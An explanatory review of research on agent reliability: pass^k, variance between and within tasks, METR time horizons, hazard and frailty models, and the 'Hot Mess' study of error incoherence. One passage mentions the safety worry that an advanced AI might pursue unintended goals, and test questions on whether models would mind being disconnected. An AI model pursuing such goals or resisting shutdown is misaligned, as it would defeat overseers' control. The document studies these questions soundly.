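# Task Difficulty or Model Scale: Which Better Predicts Unpredictable Failure in Deployed AI Agents

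## What counts as an unpredictable failure, and how difficulty and scale are measured

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools. To fix a bug, for example, it opens files, edits code, runs the tests, reads the result and picks its next action. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies its tools, prompts, memory and retries. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task.

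The same agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. A language model produces text by sampling from a probability distribution, so two runs can diverge at any step. An early difference changes the agent's later inputs, and this alone can change the outcome. In *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, every run of a task starts from the same user prompt and database, and the only randomness comes from sampling the agent's and the simulated customer's messages.

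Task difficulty and model size are two candidate predictors of where a deployed agent will fail. Comparing them is hard, partly because "unpredictable" has two senses. It can mean that the same task gives different results on different runs, or that nobody can say beforehand which tasks will fail. An agent can have either problem without the other, and its average score doesn't show which it has. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that fails on particular tasks has the same accuracy as one that fails equally often at random. They measure consistency across runs and predictability of failure separately, and distinguish both from capability, meaning a model's average performance.

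### Pass rates and run-to-run variance

An agent's pass@1 on a task is the probability p that a single run succeeds, and the usual benchmark score is the average of pass@1 over tasks. Its pass^k is the probability that k runs of the task all succeed, which is p^k if the runs are independent. *τ-bench* introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer needs the right answer. By contrast, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming problems where a test can identify the successful attempt, but not customer service, where a failed first run may already have mishandled a refund.

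Evaluators can't observe p directly, but if they see c successes in n runs, they can estimate pass^k as the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. With five successes in six runs and k = 2, that is 10 groups out of 15, or 0.67. Squaring the observed success rate, 5/6, gives 0.69. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. For k above 1, evaluators also have to compute pass^k for each task and then average the results, because raising the overall pass rate to the kth power generally gives a different quantity.

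If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its run-to-run variance on that task is p(1 − p). This is zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Making a task harder therefore raises the variance if the agent nearly always solved it before, and lowers it if the agent nearly always failed. Improving the agent does the opposite. So consistency cannot steadily fall as difficulty or model size increases across the whole range of tasks.

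The two senses of "unpredictable" come together in an identity from elementary probability, the law of total variance, on which Milletarì and Kundu build their framework. Pick a task at random, run the agent once, and let Y be 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then

Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

The first term on the right is the variance between tasks, which arises because the agent succeeds more often on some tasks than on others. The second is the average variance between runs of the same task. Because Y is always 0 or 1, the left side equals μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average pass@1. Two agents with the same average pass@1 therefore have the same total variance and can differ only in how that variance is divided between the two terms.

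Two agents can each solve 90% of 100 tasks if Agent A always fails the same ten and Agent B fails each task one time in ten.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass@1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Variance between tasks | 0.09 | 0 |
| Variance within a task | 0 | 0.09 |
| pass^8 | 0.90 | about 0.43 |
| pass@8 | 0.90 | almost 1 |

Retrying doesn't help with Agent A, but it works very well with Agent B if somebody can recognise a good result. An operator who knows A's ten bad tasks can predict every one of its failures. If the tasks are new, the operator needs a visible property that distinguishes the bad ones, and length might be one. No property can distinguish B's riskier tasks, because every task carries the same risk.

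This can be put as a limit on forecasting. Let f be a forecast of success made from the task alone, before the run starts. Its expected squared error is

E[(p − f)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

A better measure of difficulty can shrink the first term. It cannot touch the second, which is the within-task variance again. For Agent A the best possible error is 0, and for Agent B it is 0.09, which is what a forecaster gets by writing "90%" against every task. (Somebody who watches the run in progress has more to go on, and may do better.)

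Many published scores cannot show which kind of agent they describe. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes researchers for often reporting only pass@1, and too often from a single run. One run per task determines the total variance, but not how much of it comes from differences between tasks and how much from differences between runs of the same task. Repeating runs also has limits, because it doesn't add new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulate an agent on 20 tasks with 20 runs each and get an average of 0.48. Treating all 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.025. Accounting for there being only 20 tasks gives 0.073, nearly three times as large.

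### Measures of task difficulty

Researchers measure difficulty in at least four ways:

- Human time: how long a skilled person needs for the task.
- Steps: how many actions the agent needs.
- Reasoning length: how much text the model generates while thinking before it answers or acts.
- Observed failure rate: how often agents fail the task.

The first two measures are both kinds of "length", but they may differ substantially, so *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives each task separate estimates of human time and the number of tool calls in a correct solution. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, finds in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents often write in one go what a programmer builds up by trial and error, and look fewer things up. A task that takes a person a long afternoon can therefore take an agent only a handful of actions. Length also depends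 on what counts as one task. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since the problems do not depend on each other. But an operator who needs the whole batch to be right still faces a very long job.

Reasoning length is available only once the run is under way, which is a practical drawback. It can also vary between runs and between models, so it reflects the model's response to the task as well as the task itself.

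Of the four measures, observed failure rate is the closest to what a deployer cares about, which also makes it the easiest to misuse. Milletarì and Kundu point out that a success probability measures difficulty relative to one agent and one grader, and the same task may be easy for another agent. Explaining an agent's failures by its own failure rate is also circular. The rate becomes a predictor when it comes from earlier runs or from other agents.

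Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, pooled METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI in general. Human time was a good guide overall, with AI difficulty rising roughly in line with its logarithm. But the relation is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so knowing that a task takes a person twenty minutes rather than five barely helps a deployer predict whether an agent will complete it.

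The time a task takes humans is a less reliable predictor of AI success outside METR's software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian recount that METR found a low correlation between the two on video understanding, and that Mertens and colleagues found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In a METR (2026) piece on the limits of the method, one of the original study's authors discusses SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. The price of a job should be a fair proxy for the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and success, and the METR author still does not know why.

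### The time horizon

The best-known use of human time is METR's time horizon: the human task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR first hires skilled professionals to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. For 29% of the tasks, Nguyen and Fithian note, no usable measurement exists and an expert's value stands in. METR then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a curve for the probability of success p(t) on tasks of human length t:

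log[p(t) / (1 − p(t))] = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the agent's ability and β reflects how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the task length t at which log₂ t = α/β. The 80% horizon is a shorter length on the same curve. If β were 0.6, for example, it would be about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Because two parameters determine the whole curve, the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, and the METR author warns against reading it as one.

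A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. People often misread it as meaning that the agent can work alone for two hours or can safely be given any shorter task, but agents usually finish much faster than people do, and they can still fail at shorter tasks. For work where errors are costly and hard to spot, the METR author thinks success rates of 98% or more may be necessary before automation is worthwhile. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, with almost no faulty ones among them, and no current suite comes close to that.

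The estimates are also rough. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR (2026) later found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and that results become more sensitive to modelling choices as fewer tasks remain that agents cannot do. Human completion times add further error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included failed human attempts in the analysis, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend is more reliable than any single model's figure, because the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variant.

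METR warned on its page in May 2026 that its suite could not support measurements above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which call for judgment that no automatic test can grade.

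A horizon averages over tasks, so it can't separate the two senses of "unpredictable". A 50% success rate at two hours could mean that the agent always solves half of the two-hour tasks, like Agent A, or that it solves each of them half the time, like Agent B. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed tasks averaged 50%, the total variance would be 0.25, and at most 0.083 of that would come from variation between runs of the same task. At least two thirds of the variance would then come from differences between tasks of similar human length.

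Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across the whole dataset. If human time fully determined an agent's chance of success, and runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures. In fact, 83% were. The 60% figure already allows for sets that are unanimous by chance, which is common with only six runs. For example, an agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task has a better than even chance of succeeding in all six. The gap therefore needs another explanation, and I think the natural one is that agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, and that human time only partly identifies which.

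### Scale and capability

Model scale means either the number of parameters in a model (the values adjusted during training) or the amount of computation used to train it. Scale and capability are less closely related than they used to be, but they are easy to confuse because for years larger models were usually better.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had capability scores of 127 and 149, despite roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Equal loss does not prove equal size, but it places much of the gain in the later stage, reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training reinforces what works. Milletarì and Kundu report a similar result from comparing Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on simulated business tasks.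 In banking support, the average pass@1 rose from 0.48 to 0.62, but given twenty tries per task, the two versions solved almost the same share. The training had mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes do, without changing its size.

Better training methods also increase the capability developers can get from a given amount of compute. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. The estimate uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models and benchmarks on one scale without assuming that capability follows compute. On that estimate, two models trained with the same amount of compute but released a year apart are not comparable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer,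 credits most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress, though he still ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point about algorithms on X, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026).

A deployer often cannot observe a model's scale. Developers of the leading closed models seldom publish model sizes, and Kaplan writes that outside estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Anthropic did disclose that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, but readers still had to guess which ones. In a discussion of the figure on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), a commenter said it was consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 having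 used more. Open-weight models are an exception, since anybody can count their parameters. A buyer can also guess that a "mini" version is smaller than others in its product family, but won't know by how much.

Difficulty varies from task to task for a single agent, while scale is the same for every task once a company has settled on one model. Scale can help the company choose between models, but it cannot sort one model's tasks into safe and risky.

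The question therefore depends on the kind of failure. For failures that repeat, it is whether a measure of difficulty available before the run identifies the tasks with a low success rate p, and how much a larger model raises p on those tasks. For failures that occur on only some runs, it is whether p(1 − p) changes more with difficulty or with scale, after accounting for capability. Researchers study these questions with three measures. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task. Error incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance between runs. Discrimination is how well an agent's own confidence separates the tasks it will solve from those it will fail.

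## What mathematical models of long tasks predict

The simplest mathematical model of a long task is a chain of steps in which one mistake ruins the result. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability s, regardless of earlier steps. It then completes a task of T steps with probability s^T, and its run-to-run variance is s^T(1 − s^T). The table compares two made-up agents that get 99% and 99.9% of their steps right.

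| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Variance at 99% | Success at 99.9% per step | Variance at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.086 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 69 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.062 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.74 | 0.19 |

The better agent succeeds more often at every length. It is also more consistent at 10 and 69 steps, but at 300 steps its variance is four times the weaker agent's, because the weaker agent nearly always fails. The two variances are equal at about 180 steps. Each agent varies most on tasks it solves half the time, which are about 69 steps long for the weaker agent and 693 for the better one. If a company switched from the weaker agent to the better one and kept giving it 300-step jobs, failures would drop from 95% to 26%, but repeating a job would change the outcome more often.

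Taking natural logarithms, and writing ε for the error rate 1 − s, gives

ln p = T ln s ≈ −εT

Only the product of task length and error rate matters, so halving the error rate reduces failure about as much as halving the task's length. The better predictor is whichever of the two varies more across the cases being predicted. For an operator with one agent, that is length, because the error rate is fixed. For a buyer choosing an agent for one fixed job, it is the error rate. Model scale can affect failure only by changing the error rate ε.

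Small changes in ε have a large effect on success in long tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for length and find that success falls to a chosen level q after about ln q / ln s steps. Raising per-step success from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a single-step test, but it lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long with a 50% success rate. They argue that returns to scale can therefore appear to diminish on short benchmarks when they don't on long tasks.

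### Recovery and errors that breed errors

The formula treats every error as fatal, but an agent may notice a mistake and repair it. If it repairs a fraction r of its errors, the chance of a lasting error per step is ε(1 − r), which replaces ε in the formula. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none.

Small models seem to be far from that. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested agents running Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use. At least one error appeared in 96% of runs on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and in 79% on the other benchmark. The agents later corrected about 19% of their erroneous steps, as judged by a language model. If an agent repaired 19% of its errors, the length of task it can finish half the time would increase by less than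 25%.

Missing information doesn't fully explain why agents fail to recover from errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover.

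The assumption of a constant error rate does worse. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because the models were affected by their own earlier mistakes. The more wrong answers the researchers planted in earlier turns, the more later accuracy dropped. Larger models handled a long, error-free history better, but a history full of mistakes still made them less accurate. It did not have this effect on Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering.

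A good fit to s^T does not show that steps fail independently at a constant rate. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine language models on four kinds of synthetic task and compared three curves for the decline in success with task length. The s^T curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, yet in the longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. The models are old by current standards, but that doesn't affect the statistical point.

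In Mittal's rough check on scale, reliability per step rose with the logarithm of the parameter count. The correlation was 0.36, so size accounted for about an eighth of the variation. Other studies have also found departures from s^T. In *Beyond pass@1*, for example, some agents did worse on long tasks than their short-task results implied. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, independent errors are a useful null model, but actual runs tend either to go fine or to derail badly, and there is no reliable way yet to predict which.

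### Ord's half-life

Counting the steps of a real task is awkward, since an agent can do a lot or very little in one action. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with the time a person needs for the task. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each human-minute of work, however far it has come. Success then declines like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample:

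p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life h, which is the same as METR's 50% time horizon, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. That chance is the same whether an hour of work is treated as one task or as six ten-minute pieces that must all succeed.

Once the half-life is known, the formula gives the time horizon for any other success rate. An agent with a half-life of two hours would succeed on 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success on tasks of up to 39 minutes and 90% on tasks of up to 18 minutes. The limit would be under two minutes for 99% success and about ten seconds for 99.9%.

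Ord found that a constant-hazard curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter, but he compared them by eye and called for a formal test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had time horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, compared with the 0.32 that a constant hazard predicts. The curve fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies 6% success at twelve hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human curve may combine strong and weak performers.

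On this account, an agent's chance of failure depends only on how long the task is relative to the agent's half-life. Run-to-run variance peaks when the two are equal, and a larger model helps if it has a longer half-life. The account also implies that every task of a given length carries the same risk, as it did for Agent B in the previous section. METR's repeated runs of the same task have the same outcome too often for that to be right.

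### A hazard that appears to fall

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which is the usual next step after a constant hazard in survival analysis:

p(t) = exp[−(t/λ)^κ]

The parameter λ is a length of time, and a larger λ means a lower hazard throughout. The shape parameter κ determines how the hazard changes over the task. The hazard is constant when κ is 1, as in Ord's model, and rises when κ is above 1. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that survives the early part of the task is safer afterward. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI systems.

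This changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but the estimate of that parameter was significantly below 1 for every model.

The revised model predicts higher success rates on long tasks and lower ones on short tasks. For the same agent, which solves half of its two-hour tasks, setting κ to 0.6 raises the predicted success rate on four-hour tasks from 25% to 35%. But the predicted task length for 99% success falls from under two minutes to about six seconds.

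Ord notes that as models improved over the years, the shape changed little and nearly all the progress came from λ. (Statisticians call λ the scale parameter, which has nothing to do with model scale.) The data compare models of different capability, most of them of unpublished size, so they don't establish that larger models fail less per minute but have the same shape. Estimates for individual models are also noisy. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a shape close to the human one, because its 50% horizon was very long and its 80% horizon ordinary. Instead, its shape was like that of other AI systems and its λ was close to the human value, and he could not explain why.

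The data also can't show which curve to use for very reliable work. METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizon was one twentieth as long. METR explains that because its curve has only two parameters, a model that gets better at very hard tasks can get a shorter estimated 80% horizon. An operator who needs 99% success therefore can't get a safe task length from either curve.

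### How different tasks imitate a falling hazard

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) objects that a curve of success against task length cannot show how the hazard changes during a task. The points on the curve come from different tasks, and tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty.

Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of two kinds of task and has a constant hazard on each task. Its half-life is 10 minutes on one kind and 160 minutes on the other. Overall, it succeeds on 73% of 10-minute tasks. A single constant hazard would then imply 8% success at 80 minutes, but the actual figure is 36% because the agent still solves most of the easier kind. The hazard seems to fall steeply, although it is constant on every task.

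Mittal's projections appear to contain the same effect. Starting from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, Mittal projects success of 0.42 at 8 steps and 0.24 at 100. A single agent with that reliability would finish 8 steps only 2% of the time, so the projections look like averages over many separate curves. Treated as one curve, they imply a failure rate of about 10% per step over the first 8 steps and 0.6% per step after that. The rate falls because weak combinations of model and task fail early, so most of the later successes come from strong ones.

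Ord had seen the possibility in 2025 and put it in a footnote. Zhao makes it exact with a frailty model, which demographers use for populations in which some people are more vulnerable than others. Each task has its own multiplier Z on the hazard, its frailty, and the agent's chance of success on it is

p = exp[−Z(t/λ)^k]

Here k is the shape of the hazard within a task, and κ is the shape found by fitting one curve to all the tasks together. Zhao proves that a fitted κ is compatible with every k at or above it, given a suitable spread of difficulty. So a κ of 0.6 could come from hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. In one of Zhao's simulations, the hazard within each task was constant and the fitted κ was 0.53.

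METR's curve has the same limitation. It is compatible with constant hazards whenever an agent's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is true of nine of the ten strongest agents in METR's newer dataset. Even a perfectly measured curve of this sort cannot rule out a rising hazard, so more data of the same kind would not help.

Differences between tasks also affect the horizons. Jonas Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), gave each task its own difficulty in addition to its human length. Zhao explains that this separates success on a typical task of a given length from average success over all tasks of that length, and changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. Deployers can therefore predict less from length than Ord's model suggests.

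### What repeated runs add

Running the same agent on the same task twice gives information that single runs don't, because both runs share the same frailty, Z. If the runs are otherwise independent, both succeed with probability exp[−2Z(t/λ)^k], which is the probability that one run would succeed on a task 2^(1/k) times as long.

If the hazard is constant, the factor is 2, so the agent should complete a one-hour task twice in a row about as often as it completes a two-hour task once. If k is 2, the matching single task lasts 1.4 hours, and if k is 0.6, it lasts 3.2 hours. When runs nearly always agree, the agent either almost always completes a given task or almost always fails it. For a given frailty, the probability of success must then drop from near one to near zero over a narrow range of task lengths. Strong agreement between runs therefore points to a high k.

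This bears directly on where run-to-run variance appears. With frailty held fixed, the formula puts success between 90% and 10% over these ranges of task length:

| Shape within a task (k) | Longest length divided by shortest |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 170 |
| 1 | about 22 |
| 2 | about 5 |

When k is high, most failures repeat, and random ones occur only on tasks close to the agent's limit for that kind of work. A more capable model moves that limit, but results on tasks near it are still mixed.

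Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's individual runs. The older has 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs, and the newer has 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs, with many tasks in common. Zhao's estimates point to a rising hazard, the opposite of Hamilton's. Repeating the analysis with different tasks, weights and exclusions gave several hundred estimates across all the models, and none had a 95% interval entirely within the range for a falling hazard. Among agents with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the interval was entirely within the range for a rising hazard for all five in the older release and nine of ten in the newer. The central estimate of k was about 2.2 for GPT-5.2 and about 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. Zhao also cites a separate analysis of the same data by Merlet Echavarría, in which requiring four successes in a row shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3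 or 2.4, compared with the factor of 4 expected under a constant hazard.

The result for strong agents is less solid than those counts suggest. Runs launched together may agree because they share a fault, such as a broken server, which would raise the estimate of k. Zhao therefore compared runs from different batches. All five strong agents in the older release still had intervals indicating a rising hazard, but only three of the five that Zhao could test in the newer release did. Using only tasks that people had actually been timed on, the counts were three of five in the older release and none of ten in the newer one. Little evidence for a falling hazard remains, and the evidence for a rising one depends on the dataset and the quality of the human times.

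### The prefix assumption

Even a firm estimate of k from METR's data could not show whether the hazard rises as an agent works through a task or whether tasks that take people longer are harder for the agent from the start. To rule out the second possibility, an analyst has to assume that the opening of a long task is no harder than the same work would be as a separate short task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption.

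METR's data cannot be used to test the prefix assumption, because each task has only one length and each run has only one outcome, recorded at the end. When success falls with length, as it normally does, a model based on the assumption can usually reproduce the data exactly, even if the assumption is false. A test would require a checkpoint partway through a run and, ideally, the same problem at two lengths.

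Zhao built such problems out of simple arithmetic. The language model gets a starting number and two lists, and computes each new value from the last one as x_k = a_k·x_(k−1) + b_k, with every value between 0 and 9. The 24-step version of a problem is the first half of its 48-step version, and a program can check every step. In the pilot experiment, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the 24-step version, but got the same 24 steps right in only 573 of 800 runs of the 48-step version.

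Zhao set the design and main analysis of four such experiments in advance, but did not register them externally. The prefix assumption failed in all four. In the three experiments on Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the shared steps was 10 to 16 percentage points lower in the longer version. The fourth experiment used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The original problems were too easy for this model, which got the first 24 steps right in every run of a trial at length 48, so Zhao doubled the lengths to 48 and 96. Accuracy on the shared 48 steps was then 32 points lower in the longer version. The more capable model therefore had the same weakness at greater length, but the two models differ in much more than size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of scale.

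For Qwen3-8B, under the settings its developers recommend, most of the added failures came near the end of the steps that the shorter and longer problems shared. On steps 19 to 24, it failed 1.8% of the time when the problem ended there and 13.4% when the problem continued. One experiment varied the lists and the number of steps requested independently to separate the possible causes. Longer lists in the prompt lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, although they added only 144 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read text). Asking for more steps from the same lists had little effect on Qwen3-8B. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the loss in accuracy, and asking for more steps clearly lowered accuracy too.

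The hazard also rose within runs. Zhao could check this without the prefix assumption by comparing two points in the same run. If the hazard were constant, the chance of getting through 48 steps would be the square of the chance of getting through 24. In the pilot, the chance of getting through 48 steps was about 50 percentage points lower than that on average. For gpt-oss-20b, the shortfall at 96 steps was 13 points. The hazard must therefore have risen on some problems, though not necessarily on all of them.

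These arithmetic puzzles show that the prefix assumption can fail, and in the direction that would make METR's data suggest a rising hazard. They involve no tools and no changing environment, so they don't show that it fails for coding or customer service. They also complicate the calculation at the start of this section, which multiplies error rate by task length. There, a larger model could lower the rate, and length only set how long the agent was exposed to it. In Zhao's experiments, a longer task also raised the rate, even on steps that the model could do almost perfectly in a shorter task.

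Zhao split the task by giving Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct value at step 24. The model's failure rate per block of six steps fell back to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as on a fresh 24-step problem. This may be because the lists were shorter or because the model could no longer see its earlier reasoning. In a real task, someone would first have to check that the starting value was correct.

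## Experiments that separate random error from consistent error

A wrong step in one of Zhao's puzzles may be a mistake the model would repeat in every run, or one it would avoid the next time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same questions and programming tasks at least 30 times each and measured how much of the error was consistent and how much varied between runs. They then checked whether these proportions changed with reasoning length and model size.

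The motive for these experiments came from AI safety, where many researchers worry that an advanced AI might steadily pursue a goal nobody intended. Co-author Sohl-Dickstein had suggested in 2023 that smarter systems might instead be a "hot mess", whose actions serve no stable goal. Deployers can use the measurements without settling that debate.

### Bias, variance and error incoherence

When answers vary from run to run, their average squared error splits into two parts:

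error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between single answers and the average answer. Error incoherence, the share due to variance, is therefore

error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The measure is 0 when every run makes the same mistake, and 1 when the answers are right on average and all the error comes from variation between runs.

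If a multiple-choice question has options A, B and C, each answer can be written as three numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If A is correct and a model picks A in eight of ten runs and B in the other two, its average answer is (0.8, 0.2, 0) and the correct answer is (1, 0, 0). Bias² is therefore 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The squared distance from the average is 0.08 for each A and 1.28 for each B, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. Incoherence is then 0.32/(0.08 + 0.32), or 0.8.

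| Answers in ten runs (A is correct) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A eight times, B twice | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| A twice, B eight times | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| A twice, B four times, C four times | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.60 | 0.40 |

Swapping the eight As for eight Bs leaves the variance at 0.32 but cuts incoherence from 0.8 to 0.2, because most of the error is now one repeated wrong answer. So incoherence depends on how often a model is right as well as on how much its answers vary.

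The arithmetic is simpler for tasks that a run either passes or fails. If the chance of success is p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence on that task is just p. Across many tasks it is

E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

If runs are independent, incoherence is the chance that a second attempt would succeed where the first has failed. It is 0 for Agent A in the first section, which always fails the same ten tasks, and 0.9 for Agent B, which fails every task one time in ten. Assuming again that the mixed tasks averaged 50% success, METR's figures for GPT-5 on tasks of around two hours imply an incoherence of at most 0.17, so a rerun would succeed after no more than about one failure in six.

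For most of the multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues used a logarithmic version of the split. If y is the correct answer and f is the set of probabilities that a run gives to the options, then

E[cross-entropy(y, f)] = KL(y ‖ f̄) + E[KL(f̄ ‖ f)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and f̄ is the geometric mean of the runs' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. The first term on the right replaces bias² and the second replaces variance. Squared error produced similar patterns, but using a geometric mean affects the results on model size.

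### The design

The leading models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, all current in the summer of 2025. The study also included open-weight Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, which differ in size but had similar training. The models answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA and a broad range of exam questions from MMLU. They also answered safety-related questions, such as whether they would mind being disconnected.

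For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 answers to each question include three for each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. Some of the measured variance therefore comes from changes in the prompt, and an operator repeating an identical task would not see that part.

The only realistic agent task was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check the repair. The scaffold was a simple loop in which the model reasoned, ran a command and read the result, for up to 250 messages or one hour. The researchers compared 30 runs by which tests the final code passed, so two runs that repaired a bug in different ways counted as agreeing.

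They also trained small transformers, the kind of network that language models use, to imitate an optimizer. This optimizer moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters. After training, each network took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 different starting points, building on its own earlier steps. This setup let the researchers completely control the task's length, its goal and the size of the model.

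### Longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors

In every setting, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of messages, the amount of reasoning text and the total amount of text the model produced. It rose at nearly the same rate in Qwen3 models of every size.

On GPQA, bias and variance were both larger on the questions that took more reasoning, and variance grew faster. The ratio therefore rose without a fall in bias. Models were also less accurate on those questions, so random errors increased both in number and as a share of all errors.

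A model may reason longer because a question is hard, so difficulty could explain the link between longer reasoning and incoherence. To hold difficulty constant, Hägele and colleagues split each question's runs at the median reasoning length. The longer runs had much higher incoherence than the shorter ones, although their accuracy was about the same. Splitting the SWE-bench runs by number of actions gave a similar result.

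This comparison removes differences between questions, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes scatter. On many questions, a short plausible argument may lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to almost any of them. Any competent reasoner would then produce the same result, because it would come from the question itself. Causation could also run the other way. A model that is torn between two answers will probably write more before choosing one, and it will also choose differently in different runs.

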